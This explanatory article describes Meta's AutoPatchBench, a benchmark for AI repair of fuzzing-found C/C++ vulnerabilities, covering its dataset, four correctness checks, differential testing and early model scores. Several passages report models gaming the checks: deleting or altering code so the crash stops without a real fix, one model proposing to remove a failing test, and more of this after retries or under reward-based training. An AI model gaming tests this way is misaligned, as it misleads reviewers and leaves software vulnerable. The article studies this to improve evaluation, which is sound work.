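# AutoPatchBench: Meta's benchmark for AI repair of vulnerabilities found by fuzzing

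## What is AutoPatchBench, and how were its vulnerabilities chosen?

AutoPatchBench, which Meta released on 29 April 2025, is a benchmark for AI systems that repair security flaws in software. Each test case is a real vulnerability in an open-source C or C++ program, and the AI system must edit the source code to remove the vulnerability without otherwise changing how the program works. Meta took the 136 cases from ARVO, a public dataset of vulnerabilities found by automated testing. Each case includes a fix by the program's developers, which serves as the standard of comparison.

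The benchmark belongs to CyberSecEval 4, the fourth version of Meta's open-source suite of cybersecurity tests for large language models. Most of the suite measures the harm a model could do, such as how readily it helps with a cyberattack, how often it writes insecure code and how well it can run a phishing campaign. Version 4 adds two tests of defence, AutoPatchBench and CyberSOCEval, which Meta introduced together in *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025). CyberSOCEval, which Meta built with the security company CrowdStrike, covers the work of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. According to *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a model answers multiple-choice questions about how malware behaves and about reports on attackers, and gets credit only if it picks every right option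 and no wrong one.

In AutoPatchBench, the model's answer is code, and scoring it means building and running the program rather than using an answer key of that kind. Meta's *Running the AutoPatch Benchmark* recommends a computer with 80 or more processor cores and about 3 terabytes of storage for the full set, and advises allowing 24 hours for the first run. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, a 2026 adaptation of the suite for a public library of AI tests, leaves out the patching test because its prototype cannot yet build a patched program and check that the patch works.

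### A crash and its repair

Fuzzing means testing a program by feeding it many generated inputs and watching for crashes. *ARVO* (Mei, Singaria and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common form, in which the fuzzer alters existing inputs, runs the program on the results, and keeps any input that reaches new parts of the code to alter further. Much of the software worth fuzzing is a library, which runs only when another program calls it, so developers write a fuzzing harness, a small program that passes each generated input to the code under test. They also compile in sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program and print a report when it misuses memory or behaves in an undefined way. Without sanitizers, a fuzzer would miss many errors, because a C program that writes slightly past the end of an array often keeps running.

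Meta illustrates a crash with a toy function called `process_input`, which sets aside eight bytes of memory and copies the input into them:

```c
char buffer[8];
strcpy(buffer, input);
```

The standard C function `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of a string, without checking whether they fit. Seven characters and the zero byte fit, but a longer string overwrites whatever lies next in memory. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program.

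In Meta's example, the fuzzer sends a long run of the letter A and the program crashes. That run of letters is the crash input (many papers call it a proof of concept, or PoC), and anyone who has it can trigger the fault again. The crash report also contains a stack trace, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. The list has `strcpy` at the top, then `process_input`, which called it, then `main`, which called `process_input`. The mistake is in `process_input`, since `strcpy` worked as designed.

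Meta's fix replaces the call with a bounded copy:

```c
strncpy(buffer, input, sizeof(buffer) - 1);
buffer[sizeof(buffer) - 1] = '\0';
```

The first line copies at most seven characters and the second puts a zero byte in the eighth position, so the crash input is now harmless.

A much worse patch would pass the same test. Suppose a model replaces the `strcpy` line with `buffer[0] = '\0';`. The program compiles and the crash input no longer crashes it, but it now prints an empty string whatever the user types. When Meta tried out the benchmark, it saw models cheat in roughly this way, removing or altering code to stop the crash without repairing its cause. After checking that the crash has stopped, the benchmark therefore fuzzes the patched program further and compares it with the developers' version.

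In real programs, a bad patch can look sensible. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026), a later benchmark for the same kind of task, describes a case from mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. mruby compiles a script to bytecode and runs it on a virtual machine. If a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array, and the virtual machine relies on this. Because a constant in the compiler was wrong, one kind of assignment could pass 15 arguments without packing them. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it should not have read.

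The developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar assignment to part of an array still caused an out-of-bounds read. Worse, if the first argument was an array, it passed the new check and the program computed with the wrong arguments without raising an error. The stack trace did not show the faulty compiler code, because the compiler had finished running before the crash.

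### Earlier tests of AI repair

Google tried language models on bugs like these before Meta did. Nowakowski and Keller (2024), in *AI-powered patching*, described a Google pipeline that gave a model the faulty file and the sanitizer's error, tested the proposed fix, and passed the best candidates to human reviewers. A model based on Gemini fixed 15% of the bugs. After automatic testing, reviewers rejected 10–20% of the candidates in a first round. One suggested patch removed the failing test. By the time of the report, Google had accepted several hundred of the patches into its code.

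Sanitizers found the bugs in this work during unit tests, the small tests that developers write for individual pieces of code. The bugs were in Java and Go as well as C and C++. Nowakowski and Keller mention fuzzing only as a source of bugs that the method could handle later, so Meta is not quite right to cite the work as a 15% fix rate on fuzzing crashes. The mix-up is understandable, since Google's security blog described the pipeline as taking in vulnerabilities "such as those caught by fuzzing" (Google, 2024).

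A year later, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) put together GITS-Eval, a set of 178 bugs from Google's internal issue tracker, for *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*. People had reported 78 of the bugs, and automated tools had reported the other 100. Only 50 of the automated reports came from sanitizers; the other 50 concerned tests whose outcome depended on the order in which they ran. For 78% of the sanitizer bugs, Google's agent found a patch that passed the tests within 20 attempts. After reading the patches, the researchers judged that the agent had matched the developers' fix in substance for 62% of the sanitizer bugs.

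SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark in this area, consists of 2,294 Python bugs from GitHub, and fixing them is a rather different task from repairing bugs found by fuzzing. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference. A GitHub issue usually includes a person's explanation of the problem, but the steps to reproduce it may not run. A fuzzing report includes a crash input that reliably triggers the bug, an error type and a stack trace, but no explanation of the cause.

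Zhang and colleagues had also used ARVO before Meta did, running an agent on 588 of its vulnerabilities. The agent repaired 52.4% of them, but they counted a vulnerability as repaired if the crash input no longer crashed the program. By that measure, deleting the `strcpy` counts as a repair. Meta wanted a public benchmark made up entirely of fuzzing crashes, with an automatic check that would catch such a patch.

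Google has meanwhile turned its experiment into a service. Since 29 July 2026, OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, has attached AI-written patches to eligible reports of memory errors in C and C++ programs (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). Google's engineers review each patch while the scheme is in beta.

### The ARVO dataset

The AutoPatchBench cases come from the same service, OSS-Fuzz, which has run since 2016 and covers more than 1,000 projects. Its bug tracker therefore holds thousands of crashes, along with the inputs that caused them. Old reports are hard to use because a researcher has to rebuild the program as it was at the time, with the right version of every library it depended on, and some of those libraries have since moved or disappeared from the web. Mei and colleagues tried 100 random reports with OSS-Fuzz's own tool and could reproduce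 both the crash and the fix for 13 of them.

The software behind ARVO, short for Atlas of Reproducible Vulnerabilities, rebuilds programs with reported vulnerabilities. It sets each dependency back to the matching version, redirects dead download links, and compiles both the vulnerable and the fixed program. It then checks that the crash input crashes the vulnerable program but not the fixed one. In 2024 this worked for 5,651 of 8,934 reports.

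OSS-Fuzz rebuilds most projects about once a day, so its records show only which batch of changes made a crash disappear. For one bug in the image-processing program ImageMagick, the batch included 14 commits (saved sets of changes) and 83 files. To find the exact fix, ARVO builds a version from the middle of the range, tries the crash input, and repeats the process in whichever half contains the fix. This search identified a single commit for 5,001 vulnerabilities in 273 projects.

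Some of these commits are not real fixes. The search finds where the crash stops, and a developer's change, like a model's, can stop a crash without repairing the bug. Mei and colleagues compared their results with OSV, a vulnerability database run by Google. Manual checks confirmed 84 out of a sample of 100 commits that were the same in both. When the commits differed, ARVO's was correct in 56 out of 100 cases. The dataset has since grown to 6,138 vulnerabilities in 311 projects, and Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in an updated *ARVO*, report an accuracy of 89.4% for the located patches.

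Meta found two problems with ARVO as a benchmark. First, some crashes did not reproduce every time, and some came without a stack trace, which leaves a model with very little information. Meta filtered out these cases. Second, ARVO had no automatic way to judge a new patch. It could show that the developers' fix stopped the crash, but a model's patch may differ from that fix in every line and still be correct. Meta therefore added its own checks.

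### Eight filters

A case had to meet eight conditions to enter AutoPatchBench. Several concern containers, packaged software environments that behave the same way on any suitable machine.

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The reference patch (the developers' fix) changes at least one C or C++ source file outside the fuzzing harness | Changes to build scripts or settings alone, and bugs in the harness itself |
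| Two containers, one for the vulnerable code and one for the fixed code, build without error | Cases whose original environment is beyond recovery |
| The crash occurs consistently in the vulnerable container | Intermittent crashes, where a useless patch could pass by luck |
| The crash produces a valid stack trace | Crashes that give a model no place to start |
| The vulnerable code compiles in its container | Cases in which every patch would fail, whatever its quality |
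| The fixed code compiles in its container | Reference patches that break the build |
| The crash input no longer crashes the fixed code | Commits that do not stop the crash at all |
| The fixed code survives further fuzzing without a new crash | Incomplete fixes, and programs with another bug within the fuzzer's reach |

ARVO had already checked some of these conditions. The last one goes beyond ARVO's checks, and the scoring depends on it because AutoPatchBench fuzzes every AI-written patch. If the developers' own version also crashed when fuzzed, nobody could tell whether a crash came from a bad patch or an old, unrelated bug. However, this condition biases the sample towards programs in which the fuzzer finds no other bugs.

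The filters do not remove two weaknesses of ARVO. A developer's commit that only hides a bug can still meet all eight conditions if the fuzzing does not find a way around it. ARVO also includes separate crashes that the same commit fixed, and none of the conditions removes these duplicates, so two cases in the benchmark could have the same solution.

### 136 cases, or 142

The filters left 136 cases, less than 3% of the 5,001 in the 2024 version of ARVO. Meta's announcement gives no figures for the individual filters, so it is unclear which one removed the most cases. The remaining cases cover 11 crash types, such as buffer overflows.

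Meta also defined an easier subset, AutoPatchBench-Lite, for tools at an early stage of development. In each of its 113 cases, the root cause of the crash lies within one function. Only 23 harder cases remain, so the score on the full benchmark depends mostly on the Lite cases. The imbalance probably reflects the bugs themselves, since 63.5% of the fixes that Mei and colleagues analysed in 2024 touched a single file, and the median fix added six lines and removed two. A case can still be hard when its root cause lies within one function. The developers' correction to mruby was also in one function, but that function did not appear in the stack trace.

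In its instructions for running the benchmark, Meta gives different figures: 142 cases in the full set and 120 in Lite, plus a sample of 20 for people who cannot spare terabytes of storage. It also defines Lite differently there, as crashes that were fixable by "one hunk of code change", meaning one unbroken block of changed lines. The two definitions overlap but don't match, because a fix can change two separate places in the same function. Meta explains neither difference. The counts differ by only six or seven cases, but two AutoPatchBench scores are not strictly comparable unless both come from the same version of the list.

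## How does the benchmark decide whether a patch is correct?

An AI-written patch counts as correct in AutoPatchBench if it passes four checks:

1. The patched program compiles.
2. The crash input no longer crashes it.
3. Ten minutes of fuzzing with the original harness find no new crash.
4. White-box differential testing finds no difference from the reference patch. This means running the two repaired programs on the same inputs and comparing the values inside them.

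The first two checks, compiling the patched code and running the crash input, are part of the repair attempt. Meta supplies a patch generator, a program that asks a language model for a fix, applies it and runs both checks. If either check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. The fuzzing and the differential test run only after the generator has submitted a patch, so the model cannot use their results to revise it. Meta's *AutoPatch* describes statistics on the share of cases that reach each stage, but only patches that pass both later checks count as correct.

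If the generator can keep retrying against a check, it may produce a patch that passes the check but is incorrect. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired bugs with the help of AI-written tests. Of 229 first attempts that passed those tests, 50 (21.8%) failed a separate set of hidden tests. After rounds of revision against the AI-written tests, 251 patches passed them, but 64 of those (25.5%) failed the hidden tests.

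### What the first three checks miss

Compiling the patch catches little more than broken code, and rerunning the crash input tests only one path through the program. Fuzzing can also expose a patch that blocks only the reported input or adds a new memory error. But it detects only crashes, so it would miss a patch like the one that made the `strcpy` program print an empty string.

*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. One function turned a name into a number and used the number as a position in an array, without checking that the array was long enough. The developers added the missing check. A wrong patch in the study instead reversed a condition, so the function refused every valid name. The program still compiled, passed the developers' tests and no longer crashed on the input that had triggered the bug. More fuzzing would not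 bring back the crash either, because the function now stopped before it reached the array.

### Comparing the two repaired programs

If both patches changed the same function, the comparison would be fairly simple, because the test could pause each program when that function returns and look at the results. Developers and models often repair a flaw in different places, so Meta's test looks for a point in the program where the code changed by both patches has finished running.

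The test first records a stack trace each time the program calls a function that either patch changed. It pairs the traces for the reference patch with those for the AI's patch and finds their lowest common ancestor, the innermost function that appears in both. It then uses LLDB, a debugger that can pause a program and read its memory, to record arguments, return values and local variables in the function that called this ancestor. A script lists any differences in these values between the two programs. The test repeats this on a range of inputs from fuzzing.

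Here is an invented example. An image viewer has these functions, each called by the one above it:

```
main
  open_file
    load_image
      read_header   <- the reference patch changes this
      copy_pixels   <- the AI's patch changes this
```

`read_header` reads the image's width from the file and stores it. `copy_pixels` then copies a row of that width into a buffer with room for 64 pixels. In the crash input, the stated width is 1,000, so the copy overflows the buffer. If the width is over 64, the developers' patch makes `read_header` return an error before it stores anything. The AI's patch instead makes `copy_pixels` stop after 64 pixels.

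One trace runs from `main` through `open_file` and `load_image` to `read_header`, and the other ends in `copy_pixels`. Their lowest common ancestor is `load_image`, so the debugger reads the values in `open_file`, just after `load_image` returns. Reading them earlier would show a harmless difference between the programs, because the developers' version never reaches `copy_pixels` with a bad file. The table also includes a second possible AI patch, which makes `copy_pixels` return an error.

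| Input | Reference patch | AI patch that stops after 64 pixels | AI patch that returns an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 20 pixels wide | status 0, width 20 | status 0, width 20 | status 0, width 20 |
| Crash input, 1,000 pixels wide | status −1, width 0 | status 0, width 1,000 | status −1, width 1,000 |

The first AI patch fails the test because the program reports success on a file that the developers' version rejects. The second fails because the stored width is 1,000 instead of 0. If `open_file` discards the image whenever it gets an error, users couldn't notice the difference in width.

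### Rules for awkward cases

Meta acknowledges that no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so the test needs rough rules. If the analysis times out on both programs, the test treats them as equivalent. A patch can therefore pass on some inputs without any comparison.

The test runs each input three times and ignores any value that changes between runs, such as a random number. It also ignores every field with "build" or "time" in its name. Meta added this rule because build identifiers stay the same within one program but differ between two patched versions, which caused false alarms. The rule is so broad that the test would miss a real error in a field called `timeout`.

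In some cases, the program with the reference patch never reached the point of comparison when run on the crash input, so there was nothing to compare for the most important input. Meta does not explain how it scores a generated patch in these cases.

### Meta's check by hand

To find out how well the differential test works, Meta took 44 patches that had passed the ten minutes of fuzzing and, with help from security experts, compared each one with the reference patch. Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's own models, had written all 44.

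| Human judgement | Passed the differential test | Failed the differential test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong | 7 | 32 | 39 |
| Total | 12 | 32 | 44 |

The test agreed with the human judgement on 5 + 32 = 37 of the 44 patches, an accuracy of 84.1%. A test that rejected every patch would have scored higher, at 39/44 or 88.6%, because 39 of the patches were wrong.

Precision, the share of accepted patches that are really correct, is 5/12, or 41.7%. On this sample, the benchmark would therefore count 12 patches as correct when only five were. With only 12 accepted patches, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 15% to 72%.

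Recall is the share of correct patches that the test accepts. The test accepted all five correct patches in Meta's sample, a recall of 100%, but five patches are very little evidence. A test that wrongly rejects 30% of correct patches would still accept all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). At the 95% confidence level, the result rules out only a recall below about 55%.

The sample was also easy in this respect, because it came from the easier AutoPatchBench-Lite and the patch generator could change only functions in the stack trace. The generator therefore had little opportunity to produce a correct fix somewhere unexpected, the kind the test seems most likely to reject.

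Meta presents the test as a filter and says that people still need to review the patches it accepts. The results support that use, because a reviewer who read only the 12 accepted patches and skipped the other 32 would still have found all five correct ones.

The filter needs a reference patch, which a newly discovered vulnerability does not have, so Sarker and Lahiri compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, using inputs that do not crash it. This comparison caught 64% of the behaviour-changing patches in their collection, up from 6% without it. It also flagged some of the developers' own fixes. For example, in another OpenSC bug, a function kept using memory it had already released if an earlier call returned 0. The fix also made the function stop if the call returned a negative number, where the old version had continued without crashing. Sarker and Lahiri treat a difference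 as a reason for a developer to look at the patch.

### Wrong patches that pass

Shen and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the seven wrong patches out of 12. They argue that AutoPatchBench relies on undirected fuzzing, which tries to reach as much of the program as possible and seldom finds new inputs that trigger the flaw in question. A directed fuzzer starts from the crash input, follows the same path through the program and branches off at different points. In ten minutes, directed fuzzing produced a median of 33 new crash inputs for the vulnerabilities in PatchBench, compared with 4 for undirected fuzzing.

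The extra inputs can help catch a patch that blocks only one route to a flaw. In RDKit, a chemistry library, an AI agent enlarged an array just before the point where it overflowed. The original crash input then ran safely, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values into different arrays. A poor set of inputs weakens both this check and the differential test, because both take their inputs from fuzzing.

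This objection seems right in principle, but the figures of 33 and 4 do not measure AutoPatchBench. Shen and colleagues fuzzed the vulnerable programs, while Meta fuzzes the patched ones. Shen and colleagues also chose bugs whose cause is in a different place from the crash, so the gap may be smaller for the simpler cases that make up most of Meta's benchmark.

More crash inputs would not solve the whole problem either. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared their repair tool, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex on 178 vulnerabilities. They found no statistically significant difference between the tools on any of three checks: replaying the crash inputs, running the developers' tests, and replaying fuzzed variants of the crash inputs. Human experts then compared the patches without knowing which tool had written which. For the 144 bugs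 on which both tools had passed the checks, the experts preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and judged the other 37 pairs equal. Shen and colleagues used directed fuzzing and several other checks, but found that about 7% of the accepted patches from two leading agents still left the root cause partly unfixed.

Meta's test can also accept a bad patch because of what it compares. It reads variables in the calling function, so it may miss a change that doesn't affect them, such as different text on the screen. For example, the toy `strcpy` function returns nothing and its buffer is local, so a patch that made it print an empty string could leave `main` with the same values as Meta's own fix.

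### Correct patches that fail

The second AI patch in the image viewer illustrates the opposite error. Shen and colleagues expect the differential test to reject some good patches, because two programs can behave identically and still hold different values while running. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), whose *CyberGym-E2E* benchmark covers both finding and repairing vulnerabilities, also warn that Meta's comparison can err in both directions. Many of the successful AI patches they examined repaired the same root cause as the developers' patches but at a different place in the code.

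Meta partly anticipated this by moving the comparison to a common caller. This allows for patches in different places, and it works if the two repairs leave the same values behind. All five correct patches in Meta's sample passed, but five are too few to show how often correct patches fail.

Wu and colleagues report larger samples for other tools. RGT, which uses generated tests to compare a patch with a reference version, found differences in 16 of 257 patches previously labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of the 16 were wrong and six were false alarms. PATCH-SIM, which uses no reference patch and judges a repair by how much it changes the program's execution, rejected 16 of 194 patches written by human developers (8.2%). It rejected some valid repairs because they changed the order in which the program did things. Neither tool works quite like Meta's, so these rates may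 not apply to it.

The reference patch can also cause false alarms, because developers often change more than the bug requires. In one ARVO case from OpenSC, a subtraction could go below zero and wrap round to a huge number. The developers corrected the comparison that should have prevented this, but they also added a further limit to the loop that changed the result for some harmless inputs. An AI patch that corrected only the comparison would prevent the wrap-round but still differ from the reference on those inputs. Shen and colleagues removed unrelated changes from their reference patches by hand, but none of Meta's eight filters does this.

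Malformed inputs raise a similar problem. A program can safely reject an overlong string or cut it short, and Meta names both a length check and a bounded copy as fixes for `strcpy`. If the developers chose one and the model chose the other, the differential test may count the model's patch as wrong. PatchBench accepts either response to a crash input. It compares results only for inputs that crash neither the vulnerable program nor the one with the reference patch, and it looks at final results, such as decoded values or finished files. Shen and colleagues examined all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that every one was wrong. This suggests that Meta could keep using the reference patch and avoid many false alarms by comparing results later in the program's execution.

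### The PatchDiff audit

SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 Python tasks from SWE-bench, provides the most detailed outside evidence on how often a patch that differs from the reference patch is wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches by three AI systems, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Its tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that pass with either the AI's patch or the reference patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the patches, or 29.6%. Running all the developers' own tests would have missed 215 of these.

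The researchers then examined 77 of the 260 flagged patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Between 5% and 71% of the sample were therefore false alarms, depending on how many of those 51 are correct.

Some cases were clear. In the mathematics library SymPy, a check for imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected ordinary points in one mode. The AI's patch switched the check off in that mode, so SymPy then accepted points with imaginary coordinates too. A case from the plotting library matplotlib was harder. Saving a figure failed because Python could not store one of its components. The AI's patch left the component out, and it was still missing when the figure was loaded again, whereas the developers' patch made it available. The bug report specified neither behavior, so the researchers had no basis for calling the AI's patch wrong.

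Fuzzing reports leave even more of the correct behavior unspecified, since they don't describe what the program should do. AutoPatchBench also compares internal values, so harmless differences have more chances to appear than in PatchDiff's tests. But many memory errors have a small and fairly obvious fix, so the share of undecidable cases could be lower.

Meta's reviewers used the developers' fix as a guide and sorted all 44 patches into correct and wrong, and the table has no row for uncertain ones. Such judgements are less certain than the table suggests. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, professional developers made five independent judgements on each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. Other reviewers might well have accepted some of the 39 patches that Meta's reviewers rejected.

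## How did the first tested models perform, and why did most patches fail?

In April 2025, Meta tested several language models on the 113 cases of AutoPatchBench-Lite. The models stopped the crash in about 60% of cases, but their patches passed all four checks in only 5–11%. These results partly reflect Meta's simple patch generator, which limited what the models could see and change.

### Meta's patch generator

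Meta wrote the generator as a baseline for other tools to beat. It repairs a crash by changing a single function, so Meta tested it only on the easier Lite cases. According to Help Net Security's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), Meta released the code so other developers could expand it.

The generator begins with the stack trace and the program's source code. It looks up each place in the code that the trace mentions and extracts the whole function around it. Then it runs this loop:

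```
start a new conversation with the model
    show it the stack trace and the extracted functions
    repeat up to five times:
        ask the model to rewrite one of the functions
        insert the new version and compile the program
        if the build fails, return the error and try again
        run the crash input
        if the program crashes, return the output and try again
        otherwise submit the patch and stop
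if all five attempts fail, start another conversation
```

In the `strcpy` example, the model would receive `strcpy`, `process_input` and `main`, and a good answer would be a new version of `process_input`. If the new version were missing a semicolon, the generator would send the compiler's error message to the model and prompt it again.

Each conversation is one trajectory. Starting a new one removes the failed attempts from the model's input, so that the model doesn't stay stuck on a wrong idea. Meta limited each trajectory to five steps and also set a limit of ten retries. It doesn't explain how the two limits combine, but it reports results up to the tenth iteration, which suggests about ten attempts per case rather than ten full trajectories.

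In its sample prompt, Meta tells the model to assume that the root cause is in one of the functions shown and to return a complete rewrite of the faulty function. The real prompt is longer, and Meta split it into parts to encourage step-by-step reasoning. The model cannot open other files or search the code.

However, the generator handles building and testing, which can be much of the work in C and C++. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, gave an AI agent instructions for building and testing each program. With these instructions, the share of C and C++ crashes the agent stopped rose by about 20 percentage points.

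### The first scores

The tested models included Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini produced a patch that compiled and stopped the crash in 61.1% of the cases, or 69 of 113. Only 5.3%, or six cases, ended with a patch that also passed the fuzzing and the differential test. For Llama, Meta gives the number of patches left after each check, and the experts' review adds a final row:

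| Stage | Cases left | Share of the 113 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patch compiles and stops the crash | 73 | 64.6% |
| Patch passes ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 | 38.9% |
| Patch passes the differential test | 12 | 10.6% |
| Experts judge the patch correct | 5 | 4.4% |

Llama scored 10.6% on the benchmark, but the experts judged that it had correctly repaired 4.4% of the cases. About one in 15 of its patches that stopped a crash was correct. The experts did not review the 29 patches that failed fuzzing, and a few of those could be correct if the fuzzer hit an unrelated bug. Meta reports no expert review of Gemini's six successful patches.

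Meta declined to rank the models because their confidence intervals overlapped. Llama had twice as many successes as Gemini, but both had few. The 95% interval is about 6% to 18% for Llama and 2% to 11% for Gemini, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Meta calls the results preliminary and says they should only set a baseline expectation.

### What retries added

Llama produced 44 of its 73 patches on the first attempt and the other 29 on later ones. The 44 patches that passed the fuzzing are a different group, which is the same size by coincidence. At least 15 patches must be in both groups, because 44 + 44 is 15 more than 73, but Meta does not report the actual overlap.

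Retries increased the share of cases with a crash-stopping patch from 38.9% to 64.6%. The number of patches was still growing at the tenth iteration, and Meta concludes that more retries could improve results.

However, "better" here means only that more patches compile and stop the crash. Meta does not say on which attempt Llama wrote the five correct patches. If it wrote all five on the first attempt, the retries added 29 patches, and none of those the experts reviewed was correct. The gains from retries call for caution because, in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, most of the patches gained through revision failed the hidden tests.

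### Causes outside the stack trace

Meta found that crashes often result from what it calls state contamination, in which one function stores a bad value and returns, and the program crashes later when another function uses that value. By then, the function at fault may no longer be in the stack trace.

For the mruby bug, Meta's generator would have shown functions from the virtual machine to the model and told it to assume that one of them contained the mistake, so the model could not have corrected the mistake in the compiler.

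The Lite subset does not exclude such bugs, and Meta doesn't report how many of the 113 cases have this problem.

In SEC-bench, another benchmark of C and C++ vulnerabilities, Shen and colleagues found that the developers' fix was outside the functions in the stack trace in 92 of 300 tasks, or 31%. If the rate were the same in Lite, about 35 of its cases would need a fix in a function that the generator never shows to the model. That would still leave about 78 cases, far more than the five that Llama is known to have repaired correctly. Missing functions therefore probably explain only part of the failures, unless they are much more common in Lite than in SEC-bench.

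A model that can see all the code may still concentrate on the stack trace. Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, where it could read and edit the whole program. It changed a function in the stack trace in 81% of its patches. In the 92 tasks where the developers had fixed the bug outside the trace, 64% of the patches changed a function in the trace and stopped the crash. Some of these may be good repairs in a different place, but others may only block the reported crash.

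### Patches that only stop the crash

Meta does not report how many patches hid the crash without fixing the bug, but says that the later checks caught most of them. A patch can also be wrong because the model misdiagnosed the bug.

Meta saw more cheating when it asked a model to try again within the same trajectory. This may be partly because the patch generator stops at the first patch that compiles and prevents the crash. Each failed repair therefore gives the model another chance to end the search with a bad patch, such as one that deletes the code that crashes, even if the model is no more likely to cheat on the fifth attempt than on the first.

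The same weakness matters for training. Meta suggests that developers could use the tools around the generator as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If the reward depended only on compiling the program and stopping the crash, Llama would be rewarded for 73 patches. Of these, 29 would fail the fuzzing and the experts would judge another 39 wrong. Adding the fuzzing and the differential test would cut the rewarded patches to 12, but seven of those would still be wrong. Le and colleagues warn that training a model on wrongly accepted patches leads it to write more like them.

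### Meta's proposed remedies

For bugs whose cause is outside the stack trace, Meta proposes a more independent agent that can browse the code and find the root cause. This would remove a hard limit of the current generator, although the Codex results suggest that access to the code alone is not enough.

Letting a model answer "I cannot fix it" could reduce cheating. Meta notes that this might lower the success rate. But if most of the patches this eliminated would only have hidden the bug, the share of cases with a correct patch would hardly change, and reviewers would have fewer bad patches to read. Le and colleagues argue that a patch that stops the crash but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance.

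Meta has four further suggestions for making patches more accurate:

- Show the model more of the surrounding code, so that it can better judge the consequences of a change.
- Ask the model in a separate query whether the patch preserves what the program did before.
- Run several trajectories in parallel and let the model choose the patch most likely to be correct.
- Run the project's existing tests, and try again if the patch fails them.

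Parallel trajectories look promising because Meta saw the most cheating when the model had a history of failed attempts, and each trajectory starts without one. But the model can choose a correct patch only if at least one trajectory produces it and the model recognises that it is correct.

Existing tests would catch some damage to a program's normal functions, but Meta points out that their value depends on how thorough they are. Le and colleagues give an example from the programming language PHP, whose `range()` function lists the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` made PHP crash because the function treated a non-string value as a string. The developers corrected the faulty condition. An alternative patch made the function report an error at that point unless both endpoints were strings.

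Both patches stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. However, PHP is supposed to accept a number together with a numeric string, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, and the alternative patch rejected this. Only a test that the developers had added with their fix revealed the difference, and a patch generator working on a new bug would not have that test.

Meta presents all these remedies as ideas and reports no results for them.

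### Running the benchmark again

Anyone with enough processors and storage can run the benchmark on a newer model. Each case requires two containers, so the first run builds more than 200 container images, which can take a few hours. The evaluation itself can take up to eight more hours. Later runs reuse the images.

Meta estimates that the full set needs about 3 terabytes of storage, the Lite set 2 terabytes, and the sample of 20 cases 500 gigabytes, though it advises 8 terabytes for the best performance. The benchmark does not run on MacBooks with Apple's own processors.

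The benchmark's main score is the `shr_correct_patches` field in the results file, which gives the share of all cases in which the patch passed both fuzzing and the differential test. Despite its name, this share includes patches that the experts judged wrong. Two other fields, `shr_patches_generated` and `shr_passing_fuzzing`, give the shares at the earlier stages.

The file also counts cases that failed the fuzzing stage with "decode errors". A high count could mean a fault in the test setup rather than in the patches. Le and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report such technical failures separately from wrong patches.

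No one appears to have published newer AutoPatchBench scores than Meta's from April 2025. Shen and colleagues compare the benchmark's design with that of PatchBench but do not report running it, and Le and colleagues leave it out of their survey of 13 patching benchmarks and datasets. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, cite its combination of fuzzing and differential checks, but they test agents on 250 tasks of their own. One of those agents uses Gemini 4 Argon, a much newer model than the Gemini 1.5 Pro that Meta tested. We can therefore infer little from Meta's scores about how current models would do on the same cases.

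## What does a score say about the ability of AI to defend software?

An AutoPatchBench score covers only the repair of known crashes, which is one part of defending software. In the more recent 2026 studies of AI patching, the best agents stop nearly every reported crash, but between a fifth and two fifths of the patches that look successful fail a stricter check.

### Proposed and documented uses

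When Meta released the benchmark, it suggested several uses. Developers of repair tools could compare their tools on the same cases, and projects that use fuzzing could adopt the patch generator for their own crashes. Companies that train models could run the benchmark during development or use its checks as a reward for reinforcement learning. The announcement documents only one use, Meta's own trial of several models on the Lite cases, and mentions no model trained with the benchmark.

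Meta does not use AutoPatchBench in the cybersecurity section of its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which describes the tests behind its decision to release a new model in April 2026. The two tests Meta takes from CyberSecEval both measure how often the model writes insecure code. Meta acknowledges that a capable model could help defenders, but the section's practical tests mostly measure attack skills, such as breaking into simulated networks. The lack of a patching test is not very surprising, because the report is about catastrophic risks, and Meta could still use the benchmark internally.

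Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) opens with a scorecard that includes six tests of cybersecurity capability but none of patching. The scorecard does not list every test Meta ran.

### What the task leaves out

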